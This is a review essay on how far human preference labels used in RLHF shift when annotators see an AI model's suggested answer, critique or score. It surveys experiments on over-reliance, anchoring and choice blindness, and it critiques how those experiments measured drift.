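# How far preference labels move when annotators see an AI model's answer, and whether a weighted-averaging model can predict it

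## Preference labels, model suggestions and what counts as drift

A preference label records which of two model responses to the same prompt a person judged better, and sometimes by how much. These labels shape much of how large language models behave. Once a model has learned to continue text, its developer collects labels on pairs of responses and trains the model to produce more of what people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use preference labels to compare finished models.

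Annotators who choose between two responses can often see which one an AI model would pick, and their labels may then differ from the ones they would have given alone. Drift is the part of that difference that the model's answer causes. Anyone who trains or tests a model on such labels has reason to ask how large the drift is, and might also want to predict it. Researchers who study advice use a simple formula in which a person who sees someone else's numerical estimate moves their own a certain fraction of the way towards it. It is much less clear whether that formula applies to a choice between two responses when the advice comes from a machine.

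### From pairs of responses to a reward model

Annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of chat models, wrote a prompt and then chose the more helpful or safer of two sampled responses, following set criteria. Meta collected over a million such comparisons. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like responses that draw on a chatbot's memory of them, used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Developers sometimes discard the strength later. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, counted "slightly better" as "better" in its experiments.

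Nobody in this process gives a response a score. The developer infers scores by fitting a reward model, which is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 labels in 100 will favour A. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible.

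Now suppose a suggestion leads ten of the 27 people who preferred B to choose A instead. The labels split 83 to 17, and the gap that fits them best is ln(83/17), about 1.59. That gap is more than 50% larger than before, though neither response has changed. The language model then trains on the inflated gap.

More data will not necessarily fix this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, and that independent errors average out as labels accumulate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction. They write about stress among annotators and offer a hypothesis without data, but the same arithmetic applies to a suggestion that pushes many people the same way. They also describe a preference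 label well, as "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality.

### How annotators come to see a model's answer

A suggestion here means a model's answer to the labelling question that the annotator sees before giving a final label. The simplest kind is a pre-filled label. In the annotation tool Argilla, model predictions appear as answers already entered in the form, marked with a sparkle icon and, if the administrator chooses, a confidence score. According to Argilla's *Annotate your dataset*, an annotator who agrees with the answer just needs to click Submit, while one who disagrees has to edit it first. A course page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has learners review and correct labels already filled in for a dataset's first question.

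Those pages concern labelling in general, but the feature also works for preferences. An example in Argilla's *Work with suggestions and responses* attaches a model's full ranking of three replies, with a score for each, to a question called "preference". The annotator therefore sees an AI judge's pick as the default.

Critiques are less direct. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company described CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code, and said it was beginning to bring such models into its RLHF labelling. A critique of response A contains no verdict on the pair, although an annotator who reads three complaints about A and none about B can guess one. Whether the verdict is on the screen seems to matter. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Jain and colleagues found that showing raters a model's evidence while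 withholding its verdict avoided over-reliance, and that showing the verdict did not. (Over-reliance means doing worse with a wrong suggestion than with none.)

Annotators may also be allowed to ask a language model for help. The annotation tool Potato has a sidebar chat assistant for difficult cases, which its *AI-Assisted Annotation Guide* lists alongside pre-filled labels. AI judgments can also enter before the preference annotation. For the safety dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), people and an AI jointly assessed each answer's safety, and the human preference annotation built on those assessments.

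### What the Skywork-Reward-V2 annotators could see

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one such procedure in detail in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built eight reward models from 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the pairs, but any drift in those labels could spread through the dataset, because they served as examples for the language models that labelled further pairs and as training data for a reward model that filtered the rest.

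Annotators saw the conversation, the two responses and notes that language models had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for choosing between the two responses. Annotators could use search engines and leading language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. For coding tasks, they instructed a language model to run and check the code. For pairs classed as objective, a language model often marked each response correct or incorrect in advance, though the annotator still read the response. The rules prohibited full reliance on language models and left the final judgment to the annotator, and Liu and colleagues still count the result as human annotation.

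Annotators effectively saw a suggestion when the advance check marked one response correct and the other incorrect, since those marks implied which response was better. The written guideline was a weaker influence because it set out what to value but left the choice to the annotators. Anyone who consulted a chatbot could presumably have asked it directly which response was better. Another possible source of suggestions is the public datasets the pairs came from, which already marked one response as the winner. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether annotators could see that mark.

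The assistance appears to have produced better training data. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs. For the first set, annotators saw only the conversation and responses. For the second, they also saw the model-written notes, and for the third, they followed the full procedure with outside tools. The resulting reward model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4, 72.1 and 74.2 respectively. This comparison doesn't measure drift, because each set contained different pairs, so nobody can say which labels would have been different without the tools.

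In another of their results, people who relabelled the human-verified pairs without language models matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. It would be a mistake to treat the other 19% and 24% as drift caused by the tools, because people disagree anyway. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71.4% of the time.

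### Drift and error

Drift is the change in labels caused by seeing the suggestion, beyond the change that occurs without one. It can make a label better or worse. For example, an annotator might prefer a short, tidy piece of code to a long one, then see that the suggestion favours the long one. This prompts her to look again, and she changes her answer because she notices that the short version crashes on an empty file. The change counts as drift because the suggestion led to it, even though her new answer is right.

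OpenAI found both kinds of movement. People who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, but trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that the model had invented. Testing the code can show whether a label got better or worse. There is usually no such test for comparing two pieces of advice about a career change, so a researcher can measure how far those labels drift without knowing whether they improved.

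An annotator may not have a settled opinion for the suggestion to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF is based on the assumption that each annotator has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. They think this is often reasonable when the responses clearly differ in quality. For ambiguous or value-laden questions, they argue, people may form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, and a model's pick on the screen is certainly salient.

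Labels can also move towards a model's opinion for reasons that don't count as drift. The *AlpacaFarm* team compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's during the work, and at one point dropped an annotator and deleted that person's labels. If a project removes people because they disagree with a model, its labels will move towards the model even if no annotator saw a suggestion.

### Two ways to measure it

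In a before-and-after design, the same person labels a pair, sees the suggestion, and labels the pair again. The researcher learns who changed their label, in which direction and, on a graded scale, by how much. With enough pairs per person, the researcher can also estimate each person's influenceability, which is the fraction of the distance to the suggested answer that they move. But asking for a first answer changes the situation. Someone who has committed to A may defend it, or may take the second question as a hint to reconsider. Neither can happen when an annotator opens a form with the answer already filled in, because they never give a first answer.

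The alternative is to randomly assign annotators to label with or without the suggestion, which is closer to how pre-filled labels work in practice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared crowdworkers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material using a language model's suggestions with a control group who had no suggestions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, made a similar comparison, in which annotators judged the same pairs in the same interface with and without a visible advertising label. Replacing that label with a model's pick would require no other change to the design.

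Comparing separate groups reveals very little about how individuals' choices change. Suppose 60% of people choose A unaided and 70% choose it when the model suggests A. Out of every hundred people, it may be that only ten switched, all to A, or that 25 switched to A and 15 switched away because they dislike being told what to think. Similarly, *LLMAdBench* found nearly the same overall preferences in two random halves of its data (a reliability of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without), but this can happen even if many individual labels are unstable.

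A less obvious problem with the before-and-after design is that people change their minds unprompted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%), so roughly a third of the preferences did not hold even though nobody had suggested anything to the participants. The figure was 73.9% when the first preference had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". With so few judgments, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, and people asked again within minutes would probably remember their answers and repeat them more often.

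An invented experiment shows how this affects the flip rate, the share of labels that change between the first and second labelling. Four hundred people label a pair twice, and only half of them see a model's suggestion of B before the second labelling.

| First answer | Before the second answer | People | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saw the suggestion "B" | 100 | 35 |
| A | Saw nothing | 100 | 20 |
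| B | Saw the suggestion "B" | 100 | 10 |
| B | Saw nothing | 100 | 20 |

Among annotators who began with A, 35% of those who saw the suggestion switched, compared with 20% of those who didn't, so the drift is 15 percentage points. Without a control group, a researcher would report 35%, more than double the true effect.

The suggestion agreed with the people who began with B, and they switched less often than they otherwise would have. B ends up with 125 of 200 labels with the suggestion and 100 of 200 without it. A researcher who counted flips but ignored their direction might miss this difference, because the totals are similar: 45 in 200 with the suggestion and 40 in 200 without it.

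Even with the control group, a researcher can't tell which 15 of the 35 people the suggestion moved. To say anything about a particular annotator, the researcher needs that person's labels on many pairs, some shown with a suggestion and some without.

Two common explanations for why labels move are anchoring and deference. Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described, is the tendency of numerical estimates to move towards a value that people saw first, "even when that value is uninformative" (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). Deference is going along with the model because it probably knows better, or because agreeing is less work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always side with the assistant. Suggestions that annotators know to be random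 could help distinguish the two explanations, because anchoring should persist without deference to the model's knowledge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* attributes its results to anchoring and suggests that domain experts might show less of it. But experts also have less reason to defer, so comparing them with other annotators would not by itself show which explanation is right. Anchoring is also harder to apply to a bare choice between A and B, because the choice can't shift gradually the way an estimate can move from 40 to 45.

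## Measured changes in labels when annotators see a model's answer

Several research teams have tested whether labels move when annotators see a model's answer. Their annotators tagged quotes, checked facts or looked for hateful posts, but none chose the better of two responses, so the results can't establish how far preference labels move. They do give an idea of how large the shift can be and how much it depends on what annotators see.

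### A large shift in subjective labels

The 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or Skepticism", and annotators ticked every label that applied to a quote. Five people labelled each quote under each condition, and a label usually counted if at least three ticked it.

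A control group saw only the quotes. Everyone else also saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen. Some saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and others saw the same line with a heading that named AI as the source. Another group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options.

Many of these suggestions were debatable. In one quote, the speaker praises a place that has activities for children and where people "get jobs". The suggested label was "Employers", which the instructions define as an employer's influence on someone's health decisions. An annotator could reasonably tick that box or leave it empty.

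Without suggestions, the crowd gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it gave between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share also rose under stricter voting rules, from 24% to between 56% and 65% when four of the five annotators had to agree, and from 8% to between 28% and 38% when all five had to agree.

An appendix to the paper defines this overlap as the share of the model's labels that the crowd also gave, averaged over the quotes. This definition ignores any labels that the crowd added, so people who ticked every box for every quote would score 100%.

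A second measure, the F1 score, guards against this. It combines precision, which is the share of the model's labels that the crowd also gave, with recall, which is the share of the crowd's labels that the model also gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model applies "Employers" to ten quotes, the crowd applies it to eight, and six quotes get the label from both. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. If the crowd had applied "Employers" to all 200 quotes, precision would be 1, but recall would be 0.05 and F1 would be below 0.1.

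GPT-4's answers had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the control group's labels, and the same answers had an average F1 of 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Using the assisted labels as an answer key would therefore make the model look much better at the task than using the unassisted ones. When the researchers repeated this part of the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

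Some labels moved far more than others. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the label on health education by community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for the label on life after the pandemic, perhaps because the crowd and the model already understood that label the same way. The suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared. The unassisted crowd found four quotes in which the speaker based a decision on data, while the crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. A health department studying why people got vaccinated would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

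Carelessness doesn't explain this well. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent longer on each quote than the control group (66 to 79 seconds on average, compared with 54) and failed the comprehension checks about as often. But they also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions were helpful and accurate. That question explains some of the extra time, and it may have strengthened the effect by making people think about each suggestion, which ordinary annotation tools don't necessarily do.

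It is harder to tell whether the labels got better or worse. The annotators were new to a complicated set of labels, and the suggestions may have taught them what the labels meant. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels of people who saw Llama's suggestions could help test this. The two models matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62, so if people mostly copied what they saw, GPT-4 should score no better than about that against the Llama-assisted labels. A score close to 0.79 would suggest that both sets of suggestions had led people to a similar, and perhaps better, reading of the quotes.

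An individual's preference labels would probably change less, for two reasons. First, majority voting can magnify a shift that many annotators share, so each person probably moved less than the crowd did. Second, someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it, but someone comparing two responses has already considered both options.

### How the display affects over-reliance

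Fact-checking is closer in form to a preference, because it has essentially two possible answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to judge whether individual sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers had already judged the same sentences, and the majority view of three of them served as the answer key. The researchers could therefore see whether help from an AI made the crowdworkers' labels more or less accurate.

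The AI was a version of Gemini that Google DeepMind had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, its verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers.

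Most of the analysis concerns the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them, which was worse than people did alone. Jain and colleagues chose these sentences to find out whether the AI could still help people with cases it handled badly.

They divided the crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help from the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output, such as search results alone, search results with selected quotes, or the verdict with or without a confidence score. Everyone could do their own research online, and the instructions warned people with AI help that the AI could be wrong.

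Three of the groups show the pattern most clearly:

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Share of answers that matched the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | about 58% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | about 62% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 74% |

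The 45% and the last column are calculations from the published figures. They are approximate, partly because the researchers counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. The paper gives two values for the accuracy of people without help. One caption has 69.3%, but 67.3% appears repeatedly elsewhere and fits the breakdown into right and wrong verdicts.

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict shifted about 15 percentage points towards its answer. The shift was almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so they seem to have been poor at telling good verdicts from bad ones. Gains on some sentences nearly cancelled out losses on others, so most of the shift did not show up in overall accuracy, which was not reliably different from that of people without help.

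Quotes without a verdict had a different effect. When the AI was right, people who saw them agreed with it more often than people without help. When it was wrong, they agreed with it slightly less often, though that difference could easily be chance. Jain and colleagues suggest the quotes may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Selecting the quotes also seems to have mattered, because people who saw only search results were right 68.7% of the time, barely more than people without help.

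The benefit of quotes is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, so a useless display would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the same control group, and if all nine were useless, the chance that at least one would differ this much is nearly one in five. The over-reliance on verdicts with reasoning had a p-value below 0.001 and is much harder to attribute to chance.

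People also over-relied on a verdict that came with a confidence score but no reasoning. People shown only a verdict did somewhat worse than the control group when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. This inconclusive result is the most relevant one for preference labels, because a bare verdict is the closest equivalent to a pre-filled choice of A or B.

One group saw two sets of AI reasoning that argued for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people without help, though the difference could be chance. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it.

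In a further test, crowdworkers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than those who had the same incentive but no AI help.

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of crowdworkers, many of whom had by then gained more fact-checking experience. People without help were now right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences. Quotes no longer made a reliable difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The AI's verdicts were no worse than before, but because people were right more often by themselves, following the AI could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to practise, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.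 Still, a display that seems harmless in tests with newcomers might reduce the accuracy of annotators who have done the work for months.

These results are compatible with *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where the choice of display made little difference to the overlap, because all three displays in that experiment contained the model's answer. Adding the word "AI" to the heading or highlighting the labels changed how the answer looked, whereas Jain and colleagues also tested removing it.

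It's not obvious how to help annotators with a preference task without showing them the model's answer. An annotator comparing two programs could see the results of running both, but one comparing two condolence messages may have nothing to look up. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, suggest that preferences may also be easier to move than factual judgments.

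### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 participants, many more than the others, but it can't measure drift because every participant saw suggestions. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant judged whether it was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.) The researchers prepared the statements themselves so that they could decide which ones would be wrong and in what way.

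How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of errors in which the number was invented or written incorrectly, such as with two digits confused, and about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong year or scope. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for reporting emissions, they caught only 31%.

We can't tell from the 31% whether the suggestions caused drift, because the study had no group without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues regret. Although 69% of the answers accepted a wrong number, perhaps only 31% of people would have found the right number in the table without a suggestion. In that case the suggestion made no difference. If 60% would have found it, the suggestion lowered accuracy a lot.

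For one table, the difficulty of the task seems to have mattered more than the influence of the AI's suggestion. The suggested value was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways to calculate emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so most rejected a correct suggestion that they would have accepted if they had simply deferred to the AI.

The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected an AI suggestion, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong. Having to enter a value made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. They were slightly more accurate than the other half in the raw data (68% compared with 66%), but there was no difference after the researchers adjusted for other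 factors.

Preference labelling can also require extra effort from annotators who disagree with the model. Changing a pre-filled choice from A to B usually takes a click or two, which is probably too little to matter much. Disagreeing takes much more work if a project requires a written justification whenever someone overrides the model's pick. Requiring the same justification from people who agree removes that imbalance.

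Beck and colleagues describe attitudes towards AI as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. They had measured these attitudes a week earlier in an apparently unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors than people with favourable views of AI. They also rejected more correct values, but their overall accuracy was higher.

This result calls for some caution. Only 1,230 of the participants (44%) had taken the survey, and researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes toward AI. The experiment also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions in the analysis were wrong. Someone who rejects too many suggestions will do well here but might do badly with a model that is right nine times out of ten.

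Even so, an attitude that predicts behaviour a week later is the kind of stable difference needed to predict drift with one influenceability value per person, since such a model assumes that some people are consistently easier to move than others. The variation between kinds of error suggests a limit to this approach. If the same person readily corrects a misspelt number but accepts a subtle misuse of the rules, a single value won't describe how that person responds to every suggestion.

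Two other changes to the experiment had no clear effect. Some participants began with three correct suggestions and others with three wrong ones, but both groups treated the later suggestions much the same. Those who did not notice the early errors would have had no reason to become warier. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants also made no meaningful difference, which is consistent with Jain and colleagues' findings on pay.

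### What edits reveal

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) also studied acceptance, but by recording what people did to each suggestion. Its 18 volunteers labelled videos, many of them surveillance footage. They divided each video into events, gave each event a label and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on five videos from scratch and on five others for which a model had already proposed events and labels.

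The volunteers don't seem to have accepted the model's proposals passively. They left only 24.2% of the proposed segments unchanged. They adjusted the start or end of 64.7% and relabelled 50.1%, with many segments falling into both groups. They also reversed the model's classification of whether an event was normal 31.7% of the time.

Edits are nevertheless a poor measure of independence. If the model proposes that a fight begins at 40 seconds and the annotator changes this to 41, that counts as an edit, even though the same person might have chosen 50 seconds without the proposal. On average, the final start of an event was only 1.36 seconds from the model's proposal, and the final end was 1.09 seconds away. The number of edits also depends on the quality of the suggestions, because even very suggestible people will make many edits if the model is bad enough.

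The videos that people labelled from scratch provide a better comparison. When people had the model's proposals, they agreed more closely about when events began and ended. The spread of their start times fell from 1.10 to 0.80, and that of their end times from 2.10 to 1.21. The diversity of their labels hardly changed, as measured by entropy, which is higher when labels are spread more evenly over the categories. It was 1.18 without the proposals and 1.17 with them.

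This contrast in the video results may be early evidence that the weighted-averaging formula, which describes gradual movement, will fit choices such as labels less well than numerical estimates such as event times.

But the entropy of a set of labels measures only how varied they are. If 70% of people call an event normal without help and 30% do so after seeing the model's proposal, the entropy is the same. Labels could therefore move a long way towards the model's answer without any change in entropy. The study was also a small pilot, with six annotations per video across the two conditions. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore say they can't rule out subtler influence on the labels.

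Another of their measurements suggests some movement towards the model. They checked how well people's segments matched groupings of similar images, using the same type of image representation that the model used to make its proposals. The match was closer with assistance in 25 of the 30 videos. People may have followed the model's boundaries or placed their own more carefully. A more direct test would compare the labels people gave from scratch with the proposals others saw for the same video.

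### Why agreement between annotators is a weak test

The same problem affects a result that appears to show almost no influence. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for detecting hate speech in posts that combine text with an image. The annotators, graduate students with a background in psychology or sociology, saw each post alongside hints from two language models about whether the text and the image were hateful. To check whether the hints had biased the labels, the researchers asked the same annotators to label 500 new posts without them.

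They then compared how well the annotators agreed with one another, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. Sun and colleagues concluded that the hints had a negligible effect on bias.

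However, kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other, and they can all move towards the hints without agreeing more. Suppose two people label 100 posts without hints. Each calls 50 hateful, and they give the same label to 80. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Now suppose they see hints that contradict them on 20 of the posts on which they agreed, and both switch to the hinted label every time. Ten posts change from harmless to hateful and ten from hateful to harmless. They still agree on 80 posts, and each still calls 50 hateful, so kappa remains 0.6 even though the hints changed the labels on a fifth of the posts.

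A hint often leads people who would otherwise disagree to choose the same label, which should increase kappa. This happened in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where all five annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels much more often after seeing them. The small difference in kappa in the hate-speech study is therefore some evidence that the hints did not strongly influence labels on disputed posts, but it is little evidence about posts on which people already agreed.

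The comparison is also imperfect because the posts were different. If the 500 new posts were easier to judge, annotators would have agreed on them more often, which could have hidden an increase in agreement caused by the hints. The annotators had also worked with hints before working without them, and may have kept some of the same habits.

Even a perfect comparison would show little about the effect of suggestions that answer the labelling question directly, because the hints concerned the text and the image separately, while the annotators had to judge the combination. Sun and colleagues deliberately included posts in which harmless words and a harmless picture together express hatred, and posts in which a caption condemns a hateful image. An annotator who trusted the hints completely would still have to work out the final label for these posts.

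The researchers also report that kappa rose to 0.94 in both conditions after they filtered the data. This rise was almost bound to happen because the filtering removed posts on which the annotators disagreed too much, so it can't show that the remaining labels were free of influence. A further filter removed 276 posts whose majority label differed from the intended one, which for the synthetic posts was the label a model had generated the text to fit. This brings the labels closer to the model's without changing any annotator's judgment, as does dropping annotators who disagree with a model.

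### Comparing the sizes of the changes

The table below uses different units for different studies, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable. The fact-checking percentages are approximate shares of answers that matched the AI's verdict, and cover only sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

| Task | What annotators saw | Control group without suggestions | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
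| Tagging quotes by theme (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) | GPT-4's labels, as text or highlighted | Yes, different people and the same quotes | The crowd gave 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81–87% with them |
| Checking facts (Jain and colleagues) | Search results, quotes, reasoning and a verdict | Yes, different people and the same sentences | Match with the AI's verdict rose from about 58% to 74% |
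| Checking facts (Jain and colleagues) | Search results and quotes, with no verdict | Yes, different people and the same sentences | Match with the AI's verdict rose from about 58% to 62% |
| Checking emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | A number described as the AI's answer | No | Unknown; people caught between 31% and 82% of errors, depending on the type |
| Labelling events in videos (Gutiérrez and colleagues) | Proposed events and labels that people could edit | Yes, the same people and different videos | Spread of end times fell from 2.10 to 1.21; label entropy was 1.18 without proposals and 1.17 with them |
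| Identifying hateful posts (Sun and colleagues) | Separate hints about the text and the image | Yes, the same pool of annotators and different posts | Movement towards the hints unknown; kappa was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them |

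## How easily a preference between two responses changes

No published experiment seems to measure how far preference labels move when people see an AI judge's pick or score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests something similar with AI judges instead of people: whether information about an earlier evaluation affects the score a judge gives. The evidence about people is indirect and comes from experiments that showed them other kinds of information and from studies of how stable their judgments are.

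### Numbers displayed beside each option

The closest experiment used a driving game instead of text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people how different objects and terrain in the game add or subtract points. Participants then watched pairs of short drives and chose the drive in each pair that showed better behaviour.

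A control group of 42 people saw only the drives. Another 39 people also saw the points the vehicle earned in each drive. A further 43 saw each drive's "regret", the number of points the driver gave up compared with the best possible driving. The drive with more points can also have more regret. For example, a vehicle that detours for coins may be ahead on points when the clip ends, while one that heads straight for the goal has less regret.

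Participants used the numbers they were shown, although nobody told them to. A points-based formula fitted the choices of people who saw points better than it fitted the control group's choices, and a regret-based formula fitted the choices of people who saw regret better than it fitted the control group's (p < 0.01 for both). Everyone had learned the same rules, so the display seems to have changed what people meant by "better".

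A reward model's score beside each response would look to an annotator much like the numbers in the game. However, the game's numbers were correct under rules the participants already knew, and they saved people tedious arithmetic. A reward model's score is closer to an opinion, so an annotator has more reason to ignore it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also measured the effect by how well each formula predicted people's choices, which doesn't show what share of the labels changed.

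The researchers regard this kind of influence as useful because an algorithm that learns from preferences has to assume some formula for how people choose, and it learns the wrong thing if they choose differently. Reward functions learned from the influenced labels led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's labels, at nearly every training set size. Here the display moved people towards something true about the game, but a judge with poor taste would presumably mislead them just as readily.

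Subtler changes also had some effect. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, which brought people's choices closer to the intended formula in some settings but not others.

### Critiques shown to raters

Critiques are a more realistic form of help, since some developers already give them to annotators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list as many flaws as they could in a summary and then rate it from 1 to 7. For each summary, some raters worked alone and others saw up to eight model-written critiques.

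When people judged model-written summaries alone, they found flaws 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. With a model's critiques, they found flaws 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. This controlled comparison measures how a model's opinion affects people's judgments of a response, and the 0.7-point drop is fairly large.

At least some of the change was probably justified. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The critiques that raters submitted were about as likely to be valid with the model's help (71%) as without it (73%).

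It's hard to convert the 0.7 points into an effect on preferences. If a tool criticises both responses, both ratings may fall by a similar amount and the annotator may still prefer the same one. The choice is more likely to change if one response receives more critiques or more damaging ones. The model in this experiment had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so a tool that criticised only response A could put A at a disadvantage however good it was. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to compare answers, which would have been more informative here, but they found that task harder to work with and switched to single summaries.

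### Swapped choices that people didn't notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold preferences they have just expressed. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. For half of the choices, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected.

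Participants pointed out 18 of these 200 swaps (9%) and wrote justifications for the rest without objecting. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for its accuracy.

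The failure to notice swaps is striking, but it doesn't show that a suggestion would have changed anyone's preference, because Wu never asked participants to choose again after a swap. The swap also misled participants about which response they had already chosen, whereas a suggestion usually comes before the final choice and concerns which response is better. Someone with a poor memory for which text they picked but firm views on what makes a good answer would miss most swaps and still ignore most suggestions.

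The justifications themselves give a mixed picture:

| What the justification drew on | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response swapped in | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In 42 justifications, participants praised or described something in the swapped text. In 69, they still drew on the response they had really chosen, so their original judgment seems to have persisted. Another 71 justifications were too vague to show whether it had, such as a remark that the response was good. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu then checked the results by hand.

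The 91% may also overstate how many swaps people missed. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant said so in the justification, and a paid worker who suspects a glitch may prefer to keep going. Nine people who had raised no objection described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, since Wu required the two texts to differ by only a little more than a tenth, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

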